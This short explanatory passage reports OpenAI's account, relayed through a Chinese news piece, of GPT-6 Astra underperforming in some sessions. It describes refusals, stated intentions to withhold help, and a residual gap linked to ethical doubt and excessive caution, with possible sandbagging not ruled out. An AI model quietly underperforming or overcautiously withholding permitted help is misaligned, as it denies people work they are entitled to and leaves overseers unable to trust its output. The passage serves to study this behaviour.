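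Even then, the evidence may be incomplete. In most of the GPT-6 Astra sessions that first raised concern, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report, says the gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed open refusals and runs in which the model stated an intention to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hide capabilities or obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Consistent with that explanation, adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%. However, OpenAI could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.
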